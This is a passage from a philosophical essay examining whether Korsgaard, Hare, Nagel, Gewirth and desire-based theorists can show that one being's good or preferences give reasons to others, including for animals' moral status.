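Korsgaard says that animals are ends in themselves because our own laws make them so. This may seem to imply that a dinosaur's pain did not matter until humans evolved. She could reply that the law covers every creature with a good, whenever it lived. The dinosaur's pain obligated nobody at the time because there were no rational beings yet, and only rational beings can have obligations.

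The anencephalic infant is a harder case, since she will never have a point of view. Korsgaard regards an infant as a being at an early stage of its life, and a person who cannot reason as a defective member of a rational kind rather than a member of some other kind. The anencephalic infant could perhaps count as an end on similar grounds, but her status would then depend on what members of her kind should be able to do. Korsgaard would face the same objection as other accounts that give an impaired superchimp a higher status than an ordinary chimpanzee with the same mind.

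### Whether my ends must be good for everyone to pursue

In premise 1, "good absolutely" means good for someone in a way that counts from everyone's point of view. It cannot mean good for nobody in particular, since that would contradict tethering. If Ann's learning the cello is good absolutely, other people have some reason to help her, or at least to leave her in peace while she practises. When Ann decides to learn, she clearly accepts that learning the cello is worth her while, but it is less clear that she must also accept that it is good absolutely.

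Korsgaard offers two pieces of evidence that she must. One is that people expect others not to interfere with what they are doing, and even to help when they are in need. The other is that a choice binds the person who makes it. Someone who decides to write a book expects herself to keep working on days when she would rather do something else, and to give it up only if she changes her mind about whether it is worth writing. This second point shows that Ann's decision gives her a reason to practise next month, but not that it gives her neighbours a reason to do anything.

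Godfrey-Smith denies that the first point is true of him. He hopes others will not interfere with his projects and is glad when they don't. But he does not think they have a reason to help him just because they can see that what he is doing makes sense for someone in his situation. Defenders of Korsgaard can reply that the expectation holds only when other things are equal, and that Godfrey-Smith may have failed to notice what his choices commit him to. But the fact that most people have the expectation he lacks is not enough to show that he has such a commitment.

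The difficulty is clearer when two patients need the last dose of a medicine. Each can think her own survival worth fighting for without thinking that the other has any reason to give way. Korsgaard could reply that each has some reason to want the other to live, and that her own need outweighs it. That is probably true of most patients. But a patient who saw no reason to care about the other would not be confused about what she was doing if she took the medicine.

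Some people also act without thinking that their ends are good. Watson's squash player would do so if he gave in to the urge to hit his opponent. Korsgaard's premise is about what a rational agent accepts in deciding to pursue an end, so she can treat the blow as a failure of rational choice. This reply is reasonable, but it limits her argument to people who are trying to act for good reasons.

Most of us accept the stronger claim about some of our ends. A woman who catches a thief with her wallet thinks he had a reason to leave her alone, whether or not he cared about it, which is more than wishing he had stayed at home. Premise 1 is therefore true of nearly everyone, though someone who makes no claims on others could still choose and act.

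### Whether what makes other things valuable has value itself

The earlier version also requires that the power to make things good is itself good. *Rational Nature as the Source of Value* (2011) defends the claim in its title but admits that it is not obvious what being a source of value involves. Something that gives other things a property need not have that property itself. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, gives the example of an artist who paints a canvas blue without being blue. Similarly, Ann's choice might make learning the cello valuable without her power of choice being valuable.

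The philosopher Donald Regan (not Tom Regan, the defender of animal rights) criticised the Kantian view in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002). Elsewhere he reports that, although he is not depressed and has ordinary self-esteem, he looks for some deep worth in himself that makes what happens to him important and doesn't find any. He still thinks that much of what happens in his life has value, and that this matters to how others should treat him. If he is describing his attitudes correctly, a person can care about their life without supposing that they are the source of its value.

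Rae Langton (2007) raises a different problem, which Erkan sets out. If all value comes from valuing, people are ends in themselves because we value them as ends. Langton finds this paradoxical because their value as ends in themselves was not supposed to depend on anything else. She connects the problem with Maria von Herbert, a young woman who studied Kant's philosophy and wrote to him in despair. If someone in despair no longer values anything, including herself, it seems wrong to conclude that she has lost her value, and she may need others to recognise it more than ever.

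The later version does better here, because things can be good or bad for a despairing woman even when she cares about none of them. If other people treat their own good as good absolutely because they are creatures with a good, they must treat hers the same way, whatever she thinks of herself. But this protects her only as long as somebody values something. Erkan observes that, on Korsgaard's view, a society made up entirely of people like her would have no values at all.

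Korsgaard now thinks she can answer the objection about the painter without defending any general principle about sources of value. To value a person, she says, is just to treat what that person chooses or has an interest in as worth promoting or respecting. A woman who values her brother, for example, takes his interests seriously. So if Ann treats the objects of her own interests as worth pursuing only because they are her interests, she values herself.

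If that is all valuing oneself involves, even Donald Regan probably does it, since he admits to ordinary selfishness. But this also weakens the conclusion. Baehr (2003) makes this complaint about Korsgaard's earlier work in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation*, arguing that the sense in which we must value our own humanity is too thin to support a robust account of moral obligation. A burglar who takes care not to get caught values himself in this thin sense, but his caution doesn't suggest that he thinks he has a worth that others must respect.

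In *The Authority of Humanity* (2003), David Sussman defends the argument by treating the value of humanity as a kind of authority. On this view, Ann is more like a registrar, who can make two people married only if she already has the authority to do so, than like a painter, who can make a canvas blue without being blue. If Ann makes her ends worth pursuing in the same way, she must have some standing of her own. This standing is different from being precious, because we have to accept that the couple are married whether or not we admire the registrar.

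However, a registrar's authority comes from laws that other people accept, and it is not clear where Ann's would come from. Korsgaard answers that Ann gives it to herself, and that if she refused to, she would have no reasons to act at all. This may well show that Ann must treat her own choices as having authority over her, but it does not yet show that they have authority over anyone else.

Paul Guyer thinks it is a mistake to try to derive the value of persons from our commitments. According to Erkan, Guyer argues that even if we must value something in order to be rational agents, we can still ask why we should care about being rational agents. Guyer avoids this question by taking freedom to be valuable from the start. But someone who doubts that freedom has this value can reject his claim, just as they could reject the claim that caring or valuing raises a being's status. Korsgaard was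 trying to avoid starting from a claim that could be rejected in this way.

Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, treats Korsgaard's argument as transcendental. A transcendental argument starts from something even a sceptic accepts and tries to show what else must be in place for it to be possible. A common worry is that such arguments show only what we have to believe, not that the belief is true. Perhaps nobody can act without regarding himself as valuable, yet everyone who does so is mistaken. Korsgaard can reply that there is no further fact for us to be mistaken about, because on her view value results from valuing. This reply will not reassure readers who think that some things have value whether or not anyone values them.

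### Whether the regress has to end in something absolutely valuable

Nandi Theunissen challenges regress arguments at a different point. According to Walden's review of her book, the argument she discusses starts from the observation that some things are good because they can be good for something of value. Cello lessons, for example, are good because they are good for Ann. We can then ask what makes Ann valuable. Defenders of the argument think these questions must end with something whose value does not depend on benefiting anything else. Theunissen accepts much of the argument but thinks it can end in a small circle of reciprocal benefit.

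For instance, Ann's friendship may be good for her teacher while the teacher's friendship is good for Ann. Each then has value because of what she does for the other, and neither needs to have absolute value. According to Kraut, Theunissen holds that to be valuable is simply to be beneficial. But mutual benefit doesn't always seem to make something matter for its own sake. Clover feeds rabbits, and their droppings feed the clover, yet few people would conclude that the clover matters in this way. If the reason is that clover has no life that can go well or badly for it, then mattering for one's own sake depends on being a creature for whom things can be good or bad, as in Korsgaard's later version.

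Korsgaard may also be unable to give up absolute value without losing the rest of her argument. Stern and Watts (2019), in *Valuing humanity*, draw on Kierkegaard to argue that she goes too far in attributing absolute value to humanity, but that her argument does not work without it. If people were valuable only because they benefited one another, someone who was of no use to me might have no claim on me. Theunissen can reply that people also benefit themselves, but then we must ask again why one person's benefit should matter to another.

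### What I value when I value myself

Suppose I do value myself in pursuing my good. According to Premise 3, I value myself as a creature for whom things can be good or bad, but I might instead value myself as a rational being who also happens to be an animal. I would then object to pain because it is bad for a being who can reason, and I could consistently ignore the pain of pigs.

This suggestion is hard to dismiss because the earlier version of Korsgaard's argument traced the goodness of everything else to the power of rational choice. If my freedom from pain is good only because I have rationally chosen it, its value seems to depend on my rationality, and a pig cannot make its own comfort good in this way. Korsgaard replies by distinguishing the power to make a law from what the law is about. Only a citizen with a vote can help pass a law against murder, but he can still think it is bad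 to murder someone who cannot vote. Similarly, only a rational being can declare that pain is to count as bad, but she can think it is bad for other beings too.

This reply shows that a rational being can value her animal nature for itself, but not that she must. Korsgaard thinks anyone who claims not to do so is insincere or self-deceived. She compares such a person to a white man who says he values only the freedom of white men, and asks what he would think if a genetic test revealed that he was a black woman. If he were sincere, he would have to agree that his own freedom didn't matter. In another test, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested to her, you are about to permanently lose your ability to reason, but can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Korsgaard doubts you could honestly say the torture wouldn't matter.

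Most people would surely care about the torture, though some might not, especially if they thought that a being without their reason or memories would no longer be them. But this does not prove as much as Korsgaard needs. Many people care what happens to their bodies after they die because the bodies are theirs, without concluding that corpses are ends in themselves. Someone who dreads being tortured after losing his reason may likewise dread it because it will happen to him. His dread shows that he does not value himself only as a rational being, but he may still value himself only because he is himself.

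### From my good to yours

That possibility is a problem for both versions of the argument, since each ends with a step from how I treat myself to how I must treat others. An egoist might agree that he values his own power of choice, or his own good, and still ask why he should care about anyone else's.

Korsgaard thinks the egoist misunderstands the kind of value humanity has. A man may value his intelligence and work to improve it without caring whether anyone else is intelligent. Korsgaard has some doubts even about this case, since Sir Walter Elliot's vanity about his looks in Jane Austen's *Persuasion* leads him to notice and judge the looks of everyone he meets. But she grants that valuing a property in oneself may not require valuing it in others. She thinks humanity is more like citizenship, which gives those who have it a standing that others must respect. If I say that I may vote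 here because I am a citizen, and you reply that you are a citizen too, I cannot answer that only my citizenship gives a right to vote.

Other people must count my vote, and the rules that give me a vote as a citizen give one to every citizen. The comparison with voting works if the egoist has also claimed something that others must recognise. An egoist who thinks only that his own ends are worth his while has not claimed this. He is more like someone who roots for his home team without supposing that people elsewhere have any reason to join in.

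In a note to her 2004 lecture, Korsgaard considers someone who says that his concerns matter simply because they are his. She makes three replies. First, this reason would rule out duties to other people as well as to animals. Second, it is an odd basis for a claim on others, since they have no reason to think his concerns matter just because they are his. Third, he has to explain what makes the person who wakes up in his bed tomorrow the same person, and the explanation may commit him to caring about more than he intended.

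The first reply will not persuade an egoist, who is happy to have no duties to other people. The second works only against someone who makes claims on others. The third raises a problem about why an egoist should plan for his old age, but a person can care specially about his own future without a theory of personal identity. Korsgaard's case for the last step therefore depends on the strong reading of premise 1. If I think my good gives everyone a reason, I need a ground for that claim that others could accept, and "because it is mine" is not one. If I think only that my good gives me a reason, consistency requires me to admit that your good gives you a reason, but it does not require me to act on that reason.

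Michael Bukoski, in *Korsgaard's Arguments for the Value of Humanity* (2018), also argues that Korsgaard does not establish that we must value humanity in the way morality requires. Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on what she already values, objects to a related argument Korsgaard made in 1996. Korsgaard imagined someone asking why any of her roles, such as daughter, doctor or citizen, should give her reasons. Korsgaard thought that this person would finally have to endorse her identity as a human being, since she needs some roles in order to have reasons at all. Street replies that someone who has set aside all her values at once has no standard left for answering the question. If she keeps some of them, the answer depends on which ones, and they may not include humanity.

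Alan Gewirth had tried to derive morality from action in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and his argument meets the same difficulty. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. Nobody can pursue purposes successfully without freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. Every agent must therefore hold that she has a right to them.
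4. She must hold that she has this right because she is an agent with purposes.
5. So she must accept that all other agents with purposes have the same right.

Gewirth starts from a weaker assumption than Korsgaard, because the purpose in premise 1 need only be good by the agent's own standards. The difficulty arises at step 3. A burglar may need the night guard to be asleep to carry out his plan, but he does not suppose that the guard has a duty to sleep. Gewirth would say that freedom is different because an agent needs it for any plan. If she denied that others should leave her free, she would have to accept that they may interfere, and Gewirth thinks this is inconsistent with regarding freedom as a necessary good. But she might accept that they do no wrong in interfering and still resist them as hard as she can, so her need for freedom, though greater than the burglar's need for a sleeping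 guard, does not give her a right to it.

If the agent does claim a right, she has said how others should act and owes them a reason, which makes Gewirth's later steps much more plausible. Korsgaard's argument has the same structure. Both arguments show that someone who makes claims on others will find it hard to refuse similar claims in return, but not that acting requires making such claims. Gewirth's argument covers beings that act for purposes and can claim rights on that basis, while Korsgaard's later version covers any animal for whom things can be good or bad.

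If the last step fails, the egoist has to accept only that he values himself. The rest of us are committed to more, because we make claims on others. If a woman thinks others have a reason not to hurt her because of how bad it is to be hurt, she already accepts that what is bad for one creature can give reasons to another. She cannot then dismiss a pig's pain on the grounds that the pig can't reason, or the pain of Ann's counterpart on the grounds that it is made of silicon, since her own complaint did not depend on her reasoning or her flesh.

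## How one being's preferences can give another being reasons

Ann's wish to learn the cello may give her a reason to practise. Whether it also gives her neighbour a reason to put up with the noise is a separate question, because even an excellent reason for Ann may not be a reason for anyone else. Both questions matter if moral status depends on interests. A being with moral status gives reasons to every moral agent, so we need to explain why what the being wants affects what others should do. Korsgaard argues from what each of us accepts by pursuing our own good, but an egoist who makes no claims on others can escape her argument. Other philosophers begin with what it is to have a reason.

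### Whether wanting something gives you a reason to get it

Subjectivists about reasons hold that an agent's reasons ultimately depend on what she wants or values, or would want after informed reflection. Bernard Williams gives the best-known defence of this view in *Internal and external reasons*. He calls everything in an agent that could move her to act her "subjective motivational set". The set includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, none of which need be selfish. An agent has an internal reason to do something if she could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from what is already in her set. An external reason would be one she had regardless of what her set contained.

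On this view people can be wrong about their reasons. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. Deliberation can also reveal reasons a person had overlooked. Ann might realize she can satisfy two competing desires by acting on one today and the other tomorrow, or she might imagine an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it.

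Williams takes his main example from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family wants him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family may still insist that he has a reason to enlist. Williams thinks this claim is either false or unclear.

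Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. Family honour could explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to see it as a reason, and he would then have a new motive. The family needs to say that he could acquire this motive by reasoning correctly, and not just by being swayed by a stirring speech. But Williams cannot see what Owen would be reasoning from except his present motives, and if Owen could reach the new motive from those, he already had an internal reason to enlist.

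Objectivists can answer that he would reason from the facts. People accept a proof's conclusion because they see that it follows, whatever they wanted beforehand, and perhaps they can see in the same way that a fact counts in favour of an action. This answer makes external reasons possible, but it doesn't help Owen's family, since few objectivists would think that having soldiers for ancestors counts in favour of becoming a soldier.

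Later subjectivists have refined Williams's view. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder imagines two men invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go because it helps explain why going would promote something he wants. Schroeder stresses that Ronnie's reason is the dancing, not his desire to dance, which only explains why the dancing is a reason for him. Sharon Street's constructivism starts from valuing instead of desire. On her view, something is a reason for Ann if her judgement that it is one survives scrutiny by the standards in her other judgements about reasons. Ann can be mistaken about her reasons, but only by those standards.

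Objectivists think that reasons come from the facts that make things worth wanting. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) claims that no reasons come from desires themselves. He accepts that we usually have some reason to do what we want, because most of what we want is worth having. Fulfilling a desire may also bring pleasure, and leaving it unfulfilled may be distressing or distracting, but then those effects give us the reason.

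People who hold the two views can therefore agree that Ann should practise but disagree about why, and about how strong her reason is. On most desire-based theories, its strength depends on how much she wants to play, whereas Parfit thinks it depends on how worthwhile playing would be. He thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having desires. If Ann asks whether she should want to play the cello, the answer on a desire-based theory can depend only on other things she wants.

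T. M. Scanlon, another objectivist, treats the idea of a reason as basic and thinks that desires normally depend on it. Someone who wants a thing usually finds her attention drawn to considerations that seem to count in its favour, but this appearance can be misleading. Scanlon describes wanting a new computer and being unable to stop looking at advertisements, even though he judges that a new one would be of no real use to him. He thinks this desire gives him no reason to buy the computer.

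### Radios, agony and Tuesdays

Warren Quinn tested desire-based theories of reasons by imagining a man who is strongly disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn thought that this disposition gives him no reason at all to turn the radios on. If a desire is just a state that moves someone to act, the man has a desire but no reason to act on it, so desires alone cannot be the source of reasons.

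Subjectivists can reply that the man has no real desire, because a desire involves feeling drawn to its object. If he took pleasure in the thought of every radio playing and felt uneasy when one was silent, it would be less strange to say he has some reason to turn them on. An objectivist will suspect that the pleasure and unease now supply the reason. Street can instead say that the man has no reason because he does not value having radios on. Both replies protect subjectivism by requiring more than a disposition to act. If that disposition alone gives the man no reason, it is hard to see how it could give a bystander a reason to turn on a radio for him.

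Parfit's agony argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), concerns someone who lacks a desire that she seems to have reason to have. It has two premises:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person would have no such reason if, even after fully informed deliberation, she did not want to avoid the agony and it would not interfere with anything else she wanted.

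Since such a person is possible, Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false.

Subjectivists may object that nobody could be in agony without wanting it to stop. Parfit agrees that agony involves intense dislike, but he distinguishes disliking a sensation while one has it from wanting, beforehand, to avoid it. A woman might know that she will hate tomorrow's pain but not care today about avoiding it. Subjectivists could say that her dislike tomorrow gives her a reason today. But then they have to explain why she should act on a desire she does not yet have, and they cannot appeal to her concern today for her future desires, because she has none. They face a similar problem in explaining why she should act on someone else's desire.

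Parfit's earlier case of Future Tuesday Indifference has the same structure. A man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. But when a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. On Monday he would therefore choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, such as that pain is shorter or milder then. Parfit thought his preference irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

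Street replies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the case seems decisive only until someone fills in the details. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of doing so. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, and on Monday he may even need to stop himself from cancelling the operation the next morning. In the second, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. If the sensations really don't trouble him that day, it is sensible to schedule the operation for then. Street concludes that what matters to someone is contingent, and that a perfectly coherent eccentric would have eccentric reasons.

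Street's reply is convincing about a man who is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes, but Parfit's man will scream and beg for the operation to stop, and he knows this on Monday. Most people will think he is making a mistake on Monday. Street can say that his plan is strange and that his Tuesday self has every reason to resist it, but she can call it a mistake only if it conflicts with something else he values.

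### The desire theory of welfare

Someone could agree with Parfit about reasons and still think that what a being wants determines how well its life goes. According to the desire theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. In its simplest form:

W = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Here W is the being's welfare, and each s is the strength of one of its satisfied desires. Suppose Ann wants her brother to recover from an illness (strength 8), wants to pass a cello exam (strength 5) and wants a dry weekend (strength 2). If her brother recovers and she passes but it rains, her welfare is 13. Some versions also subtract the strength of frustrated desires, which would make it 11.

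The simple formula counts the thirsty man's desire to drink what is in the bottle, although satisfying it would poison him. Most defenders therefore count only informed desires, meaning those a being would have if it knew the relevant facts. The thirsty man would lose his desire if he knew the bottle held petrol. This test works less well for the dog with the infected tooth, because a dog that understood infections and dentistry would be so different that we might learn little from its desires about what is good for the actual dog. A better version counts what a well-informed adviser would choose for the dog, given what the dog cares about, such as being free of pain.

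The formula also counts desires about things remote from a being's own life. Parfit imagines meeting a seriously ill stranger, strongly hoping that she will recover, and then forgetting about her. Years later she recovers, and he never hears of it. His desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone better. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, discusses an even more remote desire, to have a statue of oneself stand on a university campus after one's death. If the desire has a strength of 10 and the statue goes up, the formula adds 10 to the welfare of someone who no longer exists.

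One solution is to count only desires about one's own life. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but it is unclear whether it excludes the statue, which is after all a statue of oneself. Another is to count a desire only if its satisfaction affects one's experience. This excludes both, but it also implies that the husband who never learns of his wife's affair is no worse off for it, a result that desire theorists usually want to avoid. (The formula also counts malicious desires and desires that someone has deliberately manufactured, which raise further problems.)

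### From what is good for one being to another's reasons

Suppose we had the right theory of welfare. Getting from Ann's good to her neighbour's reasons would still take two steps:

1. It would be good for Ann if her headache stopped.
2. So Ann has a reason to make it stop.
3. So her neighbour also has a reason to help make it stop.

The agony argument and the Tuesday case are about the step from 1 to 2. The step from 2 to 3 depends on the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason depends on the agent's relation to what the reason concerns. For example, Ann has this kind of reason to relieve a headache because the headache is hers. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone.

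To get from 2 to 3, we need an argument that any agent has a reason to promote any person's happiness. Treating everyone alike is not enough, as the egoist's answer to Korsgaard showed. The egoist can accept the weaker principle that Korsgaard contrasts with this one, that any agent has a reason to promote her own happiness. That principle gives Ann's neighbour a reason to look after himself but none to look after Ann.

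### Hare's car and bicycle

R. M. Hare, who strongly influenced Singer's early views, thought the argument could start from the meaning of moral words. Rabinowicz (2009) sets out and examines Hare's reasoning in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*. For Hare, a moral judgement is a prescription, which expresses a preference about what should be done, and it must apply to all exactly similar situations, whoever is in them.

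Hare's example is a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park his car. Let us say that the motorist's preference for moving it has a strength of 3, and that the cyclist's preference against this has a strength of 2. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If the motorist judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he prescribes moving it in every exactly similar situation, including one in which he is the cyclist and has the cyclist's preferences.
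2. If he fully understands what he would want in the cyclist's place, he now wants the same thing, equally strongly, for that imagined situation.
3. He therefore has a preference of strength 3 for moving the bicycle and one of strength 2 against moving it, and he needs a single prescription for both situations.
4. The rational way to settle a conflict between one's own preferences is to weigh them by their strength.

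Since 3 − 2 = 1, the motorist should judge that he ought to move the bicycle. He would reason the same way if the bicycle were his own and moving it were a slight nuisance. If the cyclist's preference had a strength of 5, the total would be −2 and the motorist ought to leave the bicycle where it is. Both results agree with preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, weighting each by its strength.

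Hare thought premise 2 was true because of what "I" means. He argued that if I think of someone in an imagined situation as me, I already care about what that person wants. Rabinowicz doubts this. I may know that if I were a sadist I would want to hurt people, without now wanting that desire to be satisfied. He suggests that the premise needs qualifying and may describe an ideal of rationality rather than a truth about meaning. This objection is weaker in the cyclist's case because his preference is reasonable.

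Premise 3 has a more serious problem, because the two preferences are about different situations. If the motorist moves the bicycle, he satisfies his preference about the actual situation. He doesn't frustrate his preference about a situation in which he is the cyclist, because he isn't the cyclist. Hare tries to create a conflict by asking which preference is strong enough to extend to both situations, and he picks the motorist's preference about the actual situation because it has a strength of 3 and the other has a strength of 2.

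This fails when more people are involved. Rabinowicz imagines a teacher who would like to cycle to work on a fine day, though two students are waiting for him and would prefer him to drive. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and theirs against it have strengths of 3 and 2. The total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so according to preference utilitarianism he should drive. But he considers each student's position separately, so their preferences never combine against his. His 4 outweighs the 3 in one imagined situation and the 2 in the other, so he can prescribe cycling in both of these and in the actual situation.

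Ingmar Persson proposed that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. The average of 4, −3 and −2 is −1/3, so he would drive. Hare didn't want his argument to depend on pretence, and Rabinowicz agrees that people who only pretend to accept the premises would not really accept the conclusion.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had suggested another repair. The teacher needs one preference for all three situations and should choose the one that changes his original preferences the least. If he measures the change by adding the squares of the differences, the best choice is again the average, −1/3. But if he simply adds the differences, the method does not always settle the choice. For the motorist, who starts with 3 and −2, every number between them gives a total change of 5, so he could equally well prescribe moving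 the bicycle or leaving it. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share. Rabinowicz admits he does not know why a utilitarian result should depend on it.

He also considers Daniel Elstein's proposal that the teacher treat each of the three preferences as one moral consideration that applies in all three situations, and only then weigh them, which gives −1 in each situation. This is closer to Hare's idea of turning a conflict between people into a conflict within one person. But the teacher has to accept at the start that each student's preference counts morally in the situation he is actually in, which is most of what an egoist would want Hare to prove.

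A consistent egoist can avoid the conclusion more simply by making no moral judgements. If the motorist says only that he wants to move the bicycle and is going to, he has not prescribed anything for other situations. Hare accepted that someone could live this way without contradicting himself, but argued that it would usually be imprudent. The egoist could also reject premise 2. He can understand exactly how annoyed the cyclist will be, and admit that he would be just as annoyed in the cyclist's place, without now wanting anything on the cyclist's behalf.

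### Nagel's impersonal standpoint

Thomas Nagel's argument, which he first developed in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), is based on our ability to think of ourselves as one person among many. *Nagel's Internalism* sums up the book's thesis as the claim that anything genuinely valuable gives everyone a reason to promote it, for others as well as for themselves.

Korsgaard explains the argument with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Suppose I am tormenting a stranger. If a stranger were tormenting me instead, I would resent it, not just dislike it, and so I would think he had a reason to stop, namely that I hate what he is doing. But to him I am just some person. I must therefore think that anyone's suffering gives others a reason, including the suffering of the stranger I am tormenting. The argument is persuasive for anyone who feels such resentment, but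 an egoist might fight off his tormentor and hate him without thinking the tormentor had any reason to stop.

In later work Nagel stopped trying to show that the egoist contradicts himself. He describes a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why the groans from the next bed should give him any reason to want his neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness gives him a reason to want it relieved.

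Nagel supports this by considering pain without regard to who feels it. If pain were bad only for the person who has it, I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but from an impersonal standpoint it would not matter at all whether I got one. Nagel finds this very strange, since I want the pain to stop because of how it feels, not because of any personal aim of mine, and it would feel that way whoever had it.

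Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that this does not follow from the equal awfulness of everyone's pain. The two burned men's pains may be equally awful, each for the man who has it, but Nagel would need to show that the awfulness is agent-neutral. Carlson is right that there is a gap in the argument. Nagel accepts that pain could logically give reasons only to the person who has it, but he thinks the claim that it actually works this way needs an argument, and that nobody has a good one.

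The egoist can therefore take up the impersonal standpoint and say that each person has a reason to relieve his own pain. He can say this without referring to anyone in particular or contradicting himself. But he has to accept that if he has burns, the nurse has no reason to help him beyond her own aims, such as keeping her job. Williams, who thinks that all reasons are internal, agrees that an egoist is usually not irrational, though much else may be wrong with him. Nagel's argument doesn't show that the egoist's view is inconsistent, but it makes the view hard to believe, at least about pain.

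### Whether other people's ambitions give us reasons

Nagel came to think that the argument does not extend to everything people want. If Ann has a bad headache, everyone has some reason to want it to stop. If she badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a reason to practise, which may be as strong as her reason to get rid of the headache, but other people have little reason to care whether she succeeds. We can recognise that a headache is bad without sharing the sufferer's values, whereas the value of becoming a pianist depends on an aim that Ann has adopted and others have not. Nagel concludes that the fact that someone wants something is not enough to give everyone a reason to help them get it.

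Ann's ambition still affects other people's reasons, because she will enjoy succeeding or be disappointed if she fails, and those feelings matter to everyone in the way the headache does. Nagel also thinks that everyone has reason to care whether she has the freedom and opportunity to lead her own life. But on his view, a pig's desire to escape pain gives everyone a reason to help it directly, while Ann's most considered ambitions mostly do not. This is unexpected if, as some accounts hold, the capacity to value that produces those ambitions gives her a higher moral status than the pig.

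Korsgaard thinks Nagel makes ambitions look more private than they are. A mountaineer doesn't usually think climbing is valuable just because she wants to do it. She can talk about the views, the struggle with the elements and the satisfaction of overcoming fear, and a listener who doesn't want to climb can understand what she sees in it. Korsgaard argues that we should treat her ambition as a source of reasons out of respect for the mountaineer, even if we don't think climbing is valuable in itself. On this view, we have a reason to help someone nearby who needs immediate help to pursue her ambition, though we don't have to promote everyone's ambitions.

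This is an attractive answer to Nagel, but it may not cover every preference. Korsgaard says that wanting a statue of oneself on campus is just vanity, and that it may not give even the person who wants it a reason to bring it about. If so, a preference is a source of reasons only if others can see some good in what the person wants. Her account also rests on respect for our common humanity, so applying it to a pig's wants would require her later argument that animals are ends in themselves.

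### Binding others without ignoring what they want

Subjectivism easily explains why Ann's values matter to her, since her reasons come from them, but it has more trouble explaining why they should matter to anyone else. A farmer might not care about his pigs' pain, and might not come to care however clearly he imagined it. On Williams's view, we could truthfully call him cruel and say that things would be much better if he changed, but the pigs' pain would give him no reason to treat them differently. If moral status requires reasons that hold for every moral agent, the farmer's indifference would be enough to show that pigs have no moral status. Street accepts a similar result for an imaginary Caligula whose only aim is to torture people and whose values are perfectly coherent. She holds that his values give him no reason to stop, although the rest of us have every reason to stop him.

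Schroeder tries to avoid this result. He argues that a few considerations would help promote some desire of any agent, whatever her desires were, and that another person's need for help may be one of them. Such a consideration would be a reason for everyone, including the farmer. Schroeder can say that the farmer's reason for helping is the pigs' pain, not that helping gets him something he wants, just as Ronnie's reason is the dancing. But it is hard to show that relieving the pigs' pain would promote something the farmer wants, whatever his desires are. If they are few and selfish enough, relieving the pain may promote none of them, or promote one so slightly that this seems the wrong explanation of a strong reason not to hurt an animal.

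If pain is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it, as objectivists hold, the farmer has that reason whether or not he cares. Objectivists have more difficulty explaining how preferences give other people reasons. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If counting grass is not worth doing, then on Parfit's view the man's desire to do it gives nobody a reason to let him finish before mowing the lawn, although the pleasure he takes in it does. But suppose he took no pleasure in counting and would not be upset to stop, yet still thought it the most important thing in his life. Many people would say that a gardener who could just as easily mow tomorrow should wait, simply because the man cares so much about counting.

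An objectivist can explain this by saying that it is good for people to direct their own lives, even towards something pointless. This gives the gardener a reason that does not depend on what she wants or on the value of counting grass. But the explanation applies only to beings that can direct their lives. It would not apply to a pig, whose preferences would then matter only because of its pleasure and pain, or because what it wants is good for it in some other way.

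A third position is to be an objectivist about the gardener's reasons and a desire theorist about what is good for the man. On this mixed view, everyone has a reason to give any being what it wants, other things being equal, whether or not they care about that being. The view is consistent, and it gives preferences the importance that preference utilitarians think they have. But its defenders have to explain why a desire for something worthless should give a bystander a reason. If merely wanting to turn on radios gives Quinn's man no reason to do so, it is odd that his desire should give everyone else a reason. The mixed view is most plausible for desires whose frustration a being would mind, but for those desires an objectivist can say that what matters is that the being would mind.

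### Why Singer gave up preference utilitarianism

Singer was a preference utilitarian for most of his career. According to Munk Debates' *Peter Singer*, he announced in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, that he had become a hedonistic utilitarian. Hedonistic utilitarians think that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain or suffering is bad in itself.

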